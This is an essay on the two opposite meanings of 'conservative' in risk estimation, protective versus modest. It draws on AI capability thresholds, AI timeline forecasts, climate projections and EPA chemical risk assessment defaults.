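# Which direction counts as conservative when estimating AI capabilities and risks

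## Two opposite meanings of a conservative estimate

In risk assessment, a conservative estimate deliberately leans toward one kind of error, because the assessor does not know the true number and would rather miss it in that direction. The direction depends on what the estimate is for, which people who use the word often leave out. Regulators of chemicals and radiation in the United States have argued over this for about half a century. Developers and testers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use the word for both high and low estimates of what their models can do and how dangerous they are.

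A conservative estimate can be low or high, depending on which risk it guards against. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal for building AI that benefits people, illustrates this with a toll bridge. For revenue, the conservative assumption is half as many drivers as expected, because the risk is that tolls won't cover the bridge's debts. For engineering, it is ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, because the risk is that the bridge will fall down. If the expected traffic is 10,000 vehicles a day, the conservative figure is 5,000 for revenue and 100,000 for engineering, a twentyfold difference.

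Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the engineer, and listed the contrasting assumptions in a table. In futurism, the conservative assumptions are that an AI improves itself slowly and with human help, that it takes months or years to surpass human intelligence, and that someone can shut it down if the first version goes wrong. In Friendly AI, his term for AI that acts for people's benefit, the conservative assumptions are that the AI improves itself rapidly and without help, that it surpasses human intelligence in weeks or hours, and that the first version must contain no unrecoverable errors. He pointed out that a bridge built for tanks will also carry minivans, but not vice versa. He also conceded that a designer can make so many such assumptions that the problem becomes unsolvable.

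Twenty-two years later, Rob Bensinger's *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) quoted the passage to separate conservative predictions from conservative decisions. Bensinger would rather not call tame predictions about AI "conservative" at all, because doing so confuses "sounds normal" with "robust to uncertainty". A commenter on the post defined the word as taking due account of the worst case when making decisions, which covers both the accountant and the engineer. That definition seems right, and it also explains the trouble, because the two have different worst cases.

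### Protective and modest estimates

We can call an estimate protective if it is more likely to overstate a danger than to understate it, and modest if it is more likely to understate a capability or a change than to overstate it. The engineer's traffic figure is protective and the accountant's is modest.

The first definition follows one from the literature on chemical regulation. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), an appendix to a review of methods at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines conservatism as deliberately choosing, from a range of possible values, one that the assessor believes is more likely to be too high than too low. One member of the reviewing committee wrote the appendix on behalf of colleagues who shared his view. The committee belonged to the National Research Council, which gives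 scientific advice to the US government. The council and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, are both abbreviated NRC, and both figure in the history of this dispute.

A protective estimate can be high or low, and so can a modest one. The two differ when more of the quantity being estimated means more danger, as with trucks on a bridge or a model's skill at designing weapons, and they agree when more of it means less danger. For example, an engineer who assumes that steel is weaker than labeled is being modest about the steel and protective against collapse. The same is true of an AI developer who assumes that a filter for dangerous requests will catch fewer of them in use than in testing.

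### The case of a model that might help a novice

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, so the boundary moves as the technology does. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and the relevant ones here test for dangerous abilities such as attacking computer networks or assisting with biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework built on such thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, whose definitions are quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).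 "High" capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" ones bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of route, without ready precedent.

Developers also publish estimates of the risk that remains once their safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain how it decided to continue developing and deploying its models given the risks. The policy lists internal and external accountability among its aims. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but observed that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Outside readers therefore need to know whether the company's estimates are more likely to overstate or understate the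 risk.

One of Anthropic's thresholds supplies a convenient example. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Suppose that a new model answers questions about laboratory technique better than most specialists do and is good at working out why a procedure failed. Suppose also that nobody has watched a novice attempt the whole task with its help. (For obvious reasons nobody is going to watch the real task, only harmless stand-ins for parts of it.)

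A modest estimate counts only what the model has demonstrated, which is help with separate steps, and places it below the threshold. A protective estimate assumes the worse of the plausible answers where evidence is missing, and places the model above the threshold. Both are consistent with the same test results, but the modest estimate leads to a release with ordinary safeguards, while the protective one leads to classifiers that screen conversations for weapons work, controls on who may bypass those classifiers, and tighter security around the model itself.

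Evaluations often leave it unclear which risk level a model belongs in. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a range of models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and could not definitively rule out that most of them were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, the middle of three zones, where it calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. That finding doesn't settle whether the models belong in the yellow zone, so someone has to decide whether to treat them as if they do.

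Both senses of "conservative" appeared within about a month in the summer of 2026. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, used the word to mean modest. It pointed out that the worst behaviour testers find in a model is only a lower bound on the worst it could do, so most AI risk evaluations are "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks".

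In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An item on the investors' site Webull added that the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose "the more conservative rating" because it was uncertain. The word "conservative" may be the reporter's and not Anthropic's, but here it means protective. A reader who took it in the July sense would get the direction of the change wrong.

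### Probability, severity and what the assessor does not know

Risk combines the probability of a harm and its severity, which analysts often multiply to get the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of ten deaths both have an expected harm of ten deaths, though few people would regard them as the same situation. Yudkowsky used this arithmetic to compare an AI that runs a city's traffic, and is responsible for a few million lives, with an AI powerful enough to affect billions. He wrote that, on a strict calculation, a 0.1 percent chance of the second should weigh as much as a 100 percent chance of the first. He did not hold himself to strict calculation, but he accepted that severity matters as well as probability.

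Anthropic's misalignment rating has the same structure. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats the risk as an amount of expected catastrophic harm. A forum post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that the company divides this harm according to the kind of misalignment that might cause it, writes each part as a product of three terms, and argues for a verbal rating, such as "low" or "somewhat low", for most of the terms. An assessor can be cautious about any factor in a product. They may assume that an accident is likelier than the evidence suggests, that it would be worse, or both, and readers can't tell which from the final figure.

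Assessors also distinguish uncertainty, which is what they do not know, from variability, which is how people or cases really differ. More research can reduce uncertainty, but it can only describe variability more exactly. For example, radon, a radioactive gas, seeps into houses from the ground, and some houses contain far more of it than others. Measuring every house perfectly would not change those differences.

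The example of the model that might help a novice involves both uncertainty and variability. It is uncertain whether the model's advice would work in the lab, and a well-designed trial could narrow the range. Novices also vary, and a trial can't change that. A patient chemistry graduate with a rented workshop would get more out of the model than a teenager with a free weekend. An estimate for the ablest tenth of novices may therefore look protective when it is simply accurate for that group.

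The two also call for separate decisions about how cautious to be. The National Academies appendix urged the EPA to lean toward protection when scientific theories compete, but did not urge the same for differences between people. Its author reasoned that scientists have special knowledge of which theories are plausible, but much less special authority to say which people a regulator should protect. He also thought the public had been clearer about wanting safety when the truth is unknown than about how far to protect people at the extremes.

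### Upper bound, best estimate and mean

An uncertain risk has a range of possible values, but a report or regulation usually needs a single number. In an invented example, toxicologists are unsure how many cancers a solvent will cause per million people exposed, so they assign probabilities to four possible values.

| Cancers per million people | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|
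| 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 200 | 5% | 10.0 |
| Mean | | 13.6 |

The best estimate is the single most likely value or the median, the midpoint of the probability distribution. Here both are 1. An upper bound is a value that the assessor thinks the true risk is unlikely to exceed. If "unlikely" means a chance of no more than 5 percent, the upper bound is 20, and the worst case is ten times higher. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 13.6, and almost three quarters of that comes from the worst case, which has a one in twenty chance of being true.

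The mean lies so far above the best estimate because the distribution is skewed, since a risk cannot fall below zero but can be very high. The skew puts 85 percent of the probability below the mean, which makes the mean a protective estimate by the definition given earlier, even though whoever calculated it added no caution. The best estimate of 1 cannot be too high in this example and has a 40 percent chance of being too low.

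Greater uncertainty widens the gap. In an example from the National Academies appendix, a risk has a median of X and a standard error of a factor of ten in either direction. Its mean is then about 14X, close to the 90th percentile of 19X. With a factor of 25, the mean roughly equals the 95th percentile. In the solvent example, changing the last value from 200 to 400 raises the mean to 23.6, above the upper bound, while the best estimate stays at 1.

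A reader can't tell from how alarming an estimate looks whether the person who made it thinks it likely or is only being cautious. Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an extremely powerful AI arriving very fast partly because that was the conservative assumption, but also because he thought it the most likely outcome. Someone who thought the same outcome improbable could make the same assumption purely as a precaution.

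### Estimating and deciding

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk management means deciding what to do about it, given the costs, the benefits and the law. According to the National Academies appendix, a society would have to choose whether to spend a dollar or a billion dollars to save a life even if it knew every risk exactly. Caution in the estimate is a separate choice about which errors to prefer when the risk is uncertain. People disagree about it because overestimating and underestimating a risk have different consequences. A scientist who lacks evidence can withhold judgment, but a manager can't, because waiting means accepting things as they are.

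Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it are harder to separate in practice. The default assumptions that EPA assessors must use where data are missing are part of the assessment, but choosing them involves policy as well as science. In AI, the same company usually does both jobs. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The report must include both an estimate of each threat and a judgment on whether the benefits justify the risks.

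An unlabelled estimate made for one purpose can cause harm when someone uses it for the other. A manager who mistakes the solvent figure of 20 for a best estimate may add a safety margin to a number that already has one, while a manager who mistakes the figure of 1 for an upper bound will add no margin.

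## Cautious predictions, cautious decisions and the cost of each error

In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Bensinger argues that machine learning researchers have confused caution in predicting with caution in deciding. When a field is trying to automate every human cognitive ability, a researcher who predicts modest effects sounds more careful than one who predicts enormous effects. But a careful decision about such a technology must still turn out tolerably if the effects are enormous, so it can't depend on their being modest. Bensinger adds that researchers who think their only job is to predict avoid mentioning extreme outcomes because these sound too outlandish. Those outcomes then drop out of the discussion, which tilts it toward taking greater risks.

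As evidence, Bensinger cited a mid-2022 survey in which 48 percent of the machine learning researchers who responded gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. He saw little of that worry in the field's public discussion, though this was only his impression. A commenter pointed out that only 17 percent of the researchers contacted had responded, and that worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

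Another commenter used invented numbers to show why a forecaster might keep quiet. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI destroys everything of value, and their words affect only their reputation. Raising the alarm then scores −4.4 on the commenter's scale, mostly because the forecaster will probably look foolish in five years. Staying calm scores +0.8, and nobody would survive a catastrophe to blame them for it. Now suppose the forecaster has the same beliefs, but raising the alarm lifts the chance of a serious response from 2 to 2.5 percent, and such a response would give humanity a 20 percent chance of surviving. The alarm then adds 0.01 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, which matters far more than anyone's reputation.

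### Where the worst case ends

Critics asked where this kind of caution stops. One wrote that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic a million times faster. Another noted that bridge engineers have plenty of traffic data, and that their worst case is heavy trucks bumper to bumper in every lane. That case is demanding but limited. The worst case for AI has no such limit, because people disagree about what they are building and can always imagine a more powerful machine.

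Bensinger replied that he wasn't asking for much conservatism. Guarding against one-in-a-thousand risks, as designers of bridges and cars routinely do, would be conservative. He wanted people who put a scenario at one in ten to stop acting as if it were one in a thousand. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance to a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump to AI far beyond human ability. Bensinger complained that people who had adopted Christiano's views rarely engaged with that possibility or explained why they disagreed with him about it.

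The critic answered that treating a 10 percent probability as 10 percent isn't worst-case thinking and can hardly be called conservative. That seems right, but it leaves Bensinger with a stronger argument than the one about bridges. He is asking people to act on their own probabilities. A scenario then needs attention only if it is reasonably likely, however awful it is, so nobody has to plan for every disaster that someone can imagine. The argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks the probability is one in a million and can say why.

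Middling probabilities are common today, at least for smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave it a 70 percent chance.

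### Forecasts labeled conservative

AI forecasters often use "conservative" in the sense that Bensinger disliked. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when AI would become powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which she called transformative AI. Her method, which became known as biological anchors, was to estimate how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when that would become cheap enough for someone to try. Cold Takes' summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, calls estimates of an early date "aggressive" and estimates of a late date "conservative".

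| Chance of transformative AI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra's conservative estimates are cautious only about how fast the world will change. By her best guess, a government that scheduled its preparations for 2090 would have had an even chance of being at least 40 years late.

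These forecasts are now out of date. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, praises most of the model but finds its dates about twenty years too late. Cotra expected effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a 600-fold increase and the actual rate to a 140,000-fold increase.

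Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress, the discovery of more efficient ways to train models. Cotra lowered the published rates of progress because she reasoned that researchers improve faster on narrow benchmarks than they would on a transformative task. This adjustment looked careful but caused much of the error. She acknowledged that some readers would adjust the other way, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones.

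Cotra's more recent forecasts had a similar problem. In January 2026, her median prediction was that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative", meaning too low. She said the same of the 24-hour figure in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which reviewed ten of her predictions.

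Other forecasters erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. However, most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or national income by now, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about AI's progress.

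Current forecasts are still decades apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own model forecasts had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they now thought it had at under 4 percent. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel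 was forecasting a different milestone half a year earlier, which probably explains only part of the gap.

### Reticence among climate scientists

Climate science has a longer record of cautious prediction. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the NASA climate scientist Hansen (2007) described how a lawyer questioned him in a court case over car emissions in California. Hansen had asserted that unchecked emissions would probably raise the sea by more than a meter this century, and the lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't name one on the spot, although in private he had sensed deep concern among ice sheet scientists.

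Hansen thought that journals accept papers more readily if they don't push their claims too far, and that scientists who played down the danger did better at getting funding. He also thought that the fear of "crying wolf" is more immediate than the fear of "fiddling while Rome burns". He admitted he could not prove any of this.

He complained about a 2007 forecast by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters this century. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because the IPCC could not evaluate them. Readers took it as a forecast of the total rise, and journalists reported that the threat had shrunk. Readers may misread an AI evaluation in the same way if it counts only what a model has demonstrated and leaves out what nobody has tested.

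*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed several comparisons of IPCC projections with what had happened. The 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than the models simulated, and the projections left out greenhouse gases released by thawing permafrost. The first IPCC report, however, had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise, and later temperature projections were about right. Brysse and colleagues called the overall tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

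More recent evidence complicates the sea-level part of that finding. Two researchers compared projections from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements and found them remarkably accurate, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC's most likely value was a rise of 8 centimeters, and the sea rose 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the ice sheets contributed 2 centimeters more than projected, so the other sources must have contributed about 1 centimeter less. Scientists had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution, which worried Hansen most, and their overestimate of the other sources partly hid the error.

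### False alarms, misses and inductive risk

Demanding extra evidence for alarming conclusions makes it easier to miss real dangers. Suppose an assessor must decide whether an AI model gives novices enough help to put it over the weapons threshold. A false alarm is saying that the model is over the threshold when it isn't, and a miss is the reverse. Better tests can reduce both errors, but with the same tests, an assessor who demands stronger proof of danger gets fewer false alarms and more misses.

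Researchers commonly design a study to have a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist and a 20 percent chance of missing one that does. That roughly amounts to treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. This weighting may suit a journal's aim of keeping false discoveries out of print, but it is hard to defend when the missed effect would be an AI model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

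The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug didn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles wasn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

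Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let whoever must act weigh the consequences of being wrong. Rudner had already argued that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, and that a scientist needs enough evidence for that too.

Heather Douglas pointed out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers face the same choices much earlier in their work. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Calling the borderline slides cancerous risks overstating dioxin's danger, and calling them benign risks understating it. These judgments become part of the data before anyone calculates a probability. People who grade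 AI models make similar judgments, such as whether half-correct laboratory instructions count as help. Jeffrey's division of labor is still worth aiming for, because people with different stakes can use the same reported probability. But assessors should also disclose how they classified the borderline cases.

### Two formulas for the cost of being wrong

Suppose an assessor must report one number, and each unit of underestimation does *k* times as much harm as each unit of overestimation. The number that minimizes the expected harm is the *k*/(*k* + 1) quantile, meaning that the true value has a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of falling below it.

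Suppose an assessor raises the reported number one unit at a time. Each step adds 1 to the loss from error if the truth lies below the number and subtracts *k* if it lies above. Raising the number reduces the expected loss as long as *k* times the chance that the truth lies above exceeds the chance that it lies below. If *k* is 9, the two are equal when the chance that the truth lies above is 10 percent, so the assessor should report the 90th percentile.

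For the invented solvent that might cause 1, 4, 20 or 200 cancers per million people, with probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, the rule gives these answers:

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Percentile | Cancers per million to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 1 |
| 3 | 75th | 4 |
| 9 | 90th | 20 |
| 99 | 99th | 200 |

With a ratio of 9, the answer stays at 20 even if the worst case is 4,000 cancers instead of 200. The rule depends on how likely the truth is to exceed the reported number, not on how far it might exceed it. This is correct if harm is proportional to the size of the error, but it isn't cautious enough if large errors are disproportionately bad, as they are for a society that could recover from ten small accidents but not from one enormous one.

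For a date, the dangerous error is usually to expect the event too late, so the rule favors the early end of the range. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay on planning under uncertainty, reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, the 10th percentile was 2027, and the 90th was some time after 2050. Someone who thinks each year of being unprepared is nine times as bad as each year of being ready too soon should prepare for 2027. Forethought recommends that governments hedge toward early arrival in this way, and compares those that don't to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual. But it warns that people already working on AI risk may be hedging so heavily that they are really betting on an early date. Founding a research field,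 for example, is useful only if there is time for it to develop, so the relative harm of preparing too late or too early differs between projects.

Many decisions call for a yes or no rather than a number. If a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, its expected benefit is the probability of the danger times *L*, so it is worth having when that probability exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose screening a model's conversations for weapons work costs $20 million and would prevent an attack costing $10 billion. The screening is worth having if the probability of such an attack exceeds 0.2 percent. If it would stop only half of such attacks, the threshold doubles to 0.4 percent.

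The *C*/*L* rule can make some disagreements about probability irrelevant to the decision. An assessor who puts the attack at 1 percent and a colleague who puts it at 30 percent should both install the screening, even before they resolve their disagreement. Bensinger had this situation in mind when he wrote that the debate between people who think the risk medium-sized and people who think it extremely high shouldn't hold up action. This holds only for measures whose cost is low enough to justify them at the lower probability. Pausing AI development would cost far more than screening, so the difference between 1 and 30 percent could determine whether a pause is justified.

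The two formulas also apply caution in different places. The quantile rule builds it into the reported number, while the *C*/*L* rule gets it from the size of the loss. An assessor using the *C*/*L* rule should report an honest probability, because deliberately raising it would count the loss from a miss twice.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Both formulas include the cost of overreacting, which some versions of precaution leave out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to this omission. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) distinguishes weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts the weak version, which holds that regulators needn't wait for proof of harm. The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

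Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so the principle forbids them all. Long testing of a new drug protects people from side effects, but others die waiting for the drug. A ban on nuclear power removes the danger of a reactor accident, but it probably means burning more coal. In a longer paper, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2002) wrote that the principle leads "in no directions at all". He argued that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed benefits and tend to think of nature as kind.

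Defenders of the precautionary principle can answer that officials neglect distant and long-term dangers, and that a push toward precaution corrects this. The record of cautious forecasts on climate and AI gives them some support. Sunstein grants that this defense works in some settings, but points out that precaution may also harm neglected people, such as the poor who would benefit from cheaper genetically modified food.

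Sunstein's arsenic example shows how much of his objection the formulas answer. The US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. In the worst case, the arsenic allowed under the existing limit was killing over 100 people a year, but the stricter limit might save as few as six. The spending could also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent, and stresses that researchers dispute the effect.

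Suppose, to simplify, that the stricter limit would save either 100 lives or six. If every $15 million spent leads to one death, spending $200 million causes about 13 deaths. Counting lives alone, the stricter limit is worth having if it has more than about an 8 percent chance of saving 100. At $7 million per death, the chance must exceed about 24 percent. At $50 million per death, the spending causes only four deaths, so the limit is worth having in either case.

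The formulas give a direction because they compare the risks on both sides. This is close to what Sunstein recommends, and it means giving up the idea that precaution alone can settle which side to favor. Anyone who calls a choice "protective" has to name the danger it protects against. An AI filter strict enough to stop a weapons maker will also turn away some vaccine researchers, and their lost work should be counted in *C*.

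The formulas don't help when the possible loss is close to unlimited. If a safeguard would kill 1,000 people but might save all eight billion, the *C*/*L* rule justifies it at a probability of one in eight million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. At probabilities that small, someone could also argue that the safeguard itself might doom humanity, perhaps by delaying a technology that would have saved it, so the rule would both require and forbid the safeguard. Setting a minimum probability avoids this. Even the strong principle, as Sunstein defines it, requires some scientific plausibility, and Bensinger's threshold of one in ten is much stricter.

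## Default assumptions and safety factors in chemical risk assessment

Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the loss it might prevent requires a probability of harm, and for most chemicals nobody has measured one. In 1990 Congress listed 189 air pollutants as hazardous. Four years later EPA had cancer potency estimates for only 51 of them, according to the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* (1994). EPA fills such gaps with default assumptions, most of them protective, unless evidence justifies others. Because these defaults have a large effect on the final risk estimate, people who want a different estimate usually argue about them.

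### From a factory chimney to a cancer risk

Suppose a factory releases a hypothetical degreasing fluid, and EPA wants to know the cancer risk to people nearby. EPA can't put a monitor outside every house, so it uses a computer model of how the fumes spread. Say the model predicts a concentration of 3.5 micrograms per cubic meter of air at the nearest homes.

EPA's staff paper *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004) explains that for a first screening of an air pollutant, the agency starts with the most exposed person and assumes 70 years of exposure. If that person weighs 70 kilograms and breathes 20 cubic meters of this air a day, the dose is 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

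Data on how often people move house are accurate, but they don't show how long people breathe a pollutant. They suggest that people typically stay in one home for seven years, and assuming seven years of exposure instead of seventy would cut the estimated lifetime dose by 90 percent. But Adam Finkel, who wrote the National Academies appendix that defined conservatism, pointed out that people who move away from one source of a pollutant may well move close to another.

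If nobody has studied the fluid's effects on people, EPA relies on tests in rats and mice. A standard test gives each of three doses to at least 50 animals of each sex for 18 to 24 months. The top dose is usually the highest that the animals can tolerate without other serious illness. Testers need such a high dose because the groups are small. A dose that gave cancer to one animal in a hundred would have a 60 percent chance of causing no cancer in a group of 50. Critics object that doses this high can injure tissue and cause tumors that smaller doses would not.

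By default, assessors assume that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can cause it in people, and that people are at least as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested. They also count benign tumors along with malignant ones if the benign kind can turn malignant, so they count liver adenomas but not uterine polyps.

A test on both sexes of two species gives four sets of results, and EPA has traditionally used the one that shows the highest risk. Averaging all four would use more data, but Finkel denied that this would make the estimate more scientific. If people respond like the most sensitive group, including the other three makes the estimate too low.

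Suppose male mice are the most sensitive to the degreasing fluid. The best estimate of the dose that gives tumors to an extra 10 percent of them is 105 milligrams per kilogram per day, but the number of mice is small, and the lower confidence limit is 70. EPA has to convert that limit to a human dose. One common default assumes that equivalent doses rise with the three-quarters power of body weight, so the mouse dose per kilogram is divided by the fourth root of the ratio of human to mouse weight. A person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a 30-gram mouse, and the fourth root of that is about 7, so 70 milligrams per kilogram in mice becomes 10 in people. An older default, based on body surface area, would divide by about 13 and nearly double the estimated risk.

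Finally, EPA draws a straight line from this point down to zero dose and zero risk. An extra risk of 10 percent at 10 milligrams gives a slope of 0.01 per milligram. Multiplying this slope by the neighbor's dose of 0.001 milligrams gives a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000.

Starting the line at the lower limit on the dose, rather than at the best estimate, makes it steeper and raises the estimated risk from 7 in a million to 10. Under its 1986 guidelines, EPA did much the same with a more elaborate curve, using the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the slope at low doses. That limit accounts for chance variation among the test animals, but not for the possibility that mice may not predict human risk well or that the line shouldn't be straight.

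The straight line matters most because it extends far beyond the data. Animal tests can detect extra cancer rates of about 1 to 50 percent, while regulators worry about risks as small as one in a million. If the body can repair the damage from small doses, the true risk to the neighbor may be zero, as EPA acknowledged in its 1986 guidelines.

### Reference doses for other harms

For harms other than cancer, such as liver damage, EPA has generally assumed that a low enough dose does nothing. It sets a reference dose, a daily amount that it expects to carry a negligible risk, with this formula:

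*reference dose = highest dose without observed harm ÷ product of the safety factors*

The EPA calls safety factors "uncertainty factors." Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram per day. An assessor divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is 50 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 35 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

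EPA can add further factors of up to 10 if the study was shorter than a lifetime, if even the lowest dose did harm, or if important studies are missing. Setting all five factors at 10 would mean dividing by 100,000. EPA's staff paper reports that some early reference doses used a combined factor of 10,000. In 2002 an agency panel recommended setting no reference dose if the combined factor exceeded 3,000, because the result would be too uncertain.

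The factors of 10 are conventional. Some researchers have found that, for most chemicals, the harmless dose is only two or three times lower in a lifetime study than in a short one, which would make a factor of 10 larger than necessary. Others think EPA's factors are too small. Assessors can split a factor of 10 into two factors of about 3, one for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical and one for how tissues react to it. If they have good data on absorption and breakdown, they can drop that factor.

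The formula can also produce a laxer exposure limit when the study behind it is small or crude, because such a study is more likely to miss a harmful effect and so find "no harm" at a higher dose. EPA's remedy is to fit a curve to all the results, estimate the dose that causes a chosen amount of harm, and start from the lower confidence limit on that dose. A larger study narrows the uncertainty, which raises the lower confidence limit. In 2004, however, only 10 of the 355 reference doses in EPA's main database used this method, while 294 used the highest dose without observed harm.

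### Why agencies choose assumptions in advance

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a National Research Council committee, usually called the Red Book, explained why agencies need defaults. The committee regarded a default as a policy choice for use where science gives no answer. Guidelines based on science alone would give an assessor a list of plausible assumptions but no basis for choosing among them. The committee therefore held that "risk assessment must always include policy, as well as science", and wanted agencies to distinguish the two.

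Choosing a model in advance also makes cheating harder. An official who chooses separately for each chemical can pick a lenient model when regulation would be politically awkward, or a harsh one when it would be popular. A fixed choice also lets companies predict how EPA will treat a new product.

A second committee of the council reviewed EPA's methods in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). It supported the use of defaults but complained that EPA had never explained the policy behind them, or how much evidence it would need before abandoning one. In practice, the agency seemed to wait until knowledgeable scientists agreed that departing from a default was justified.

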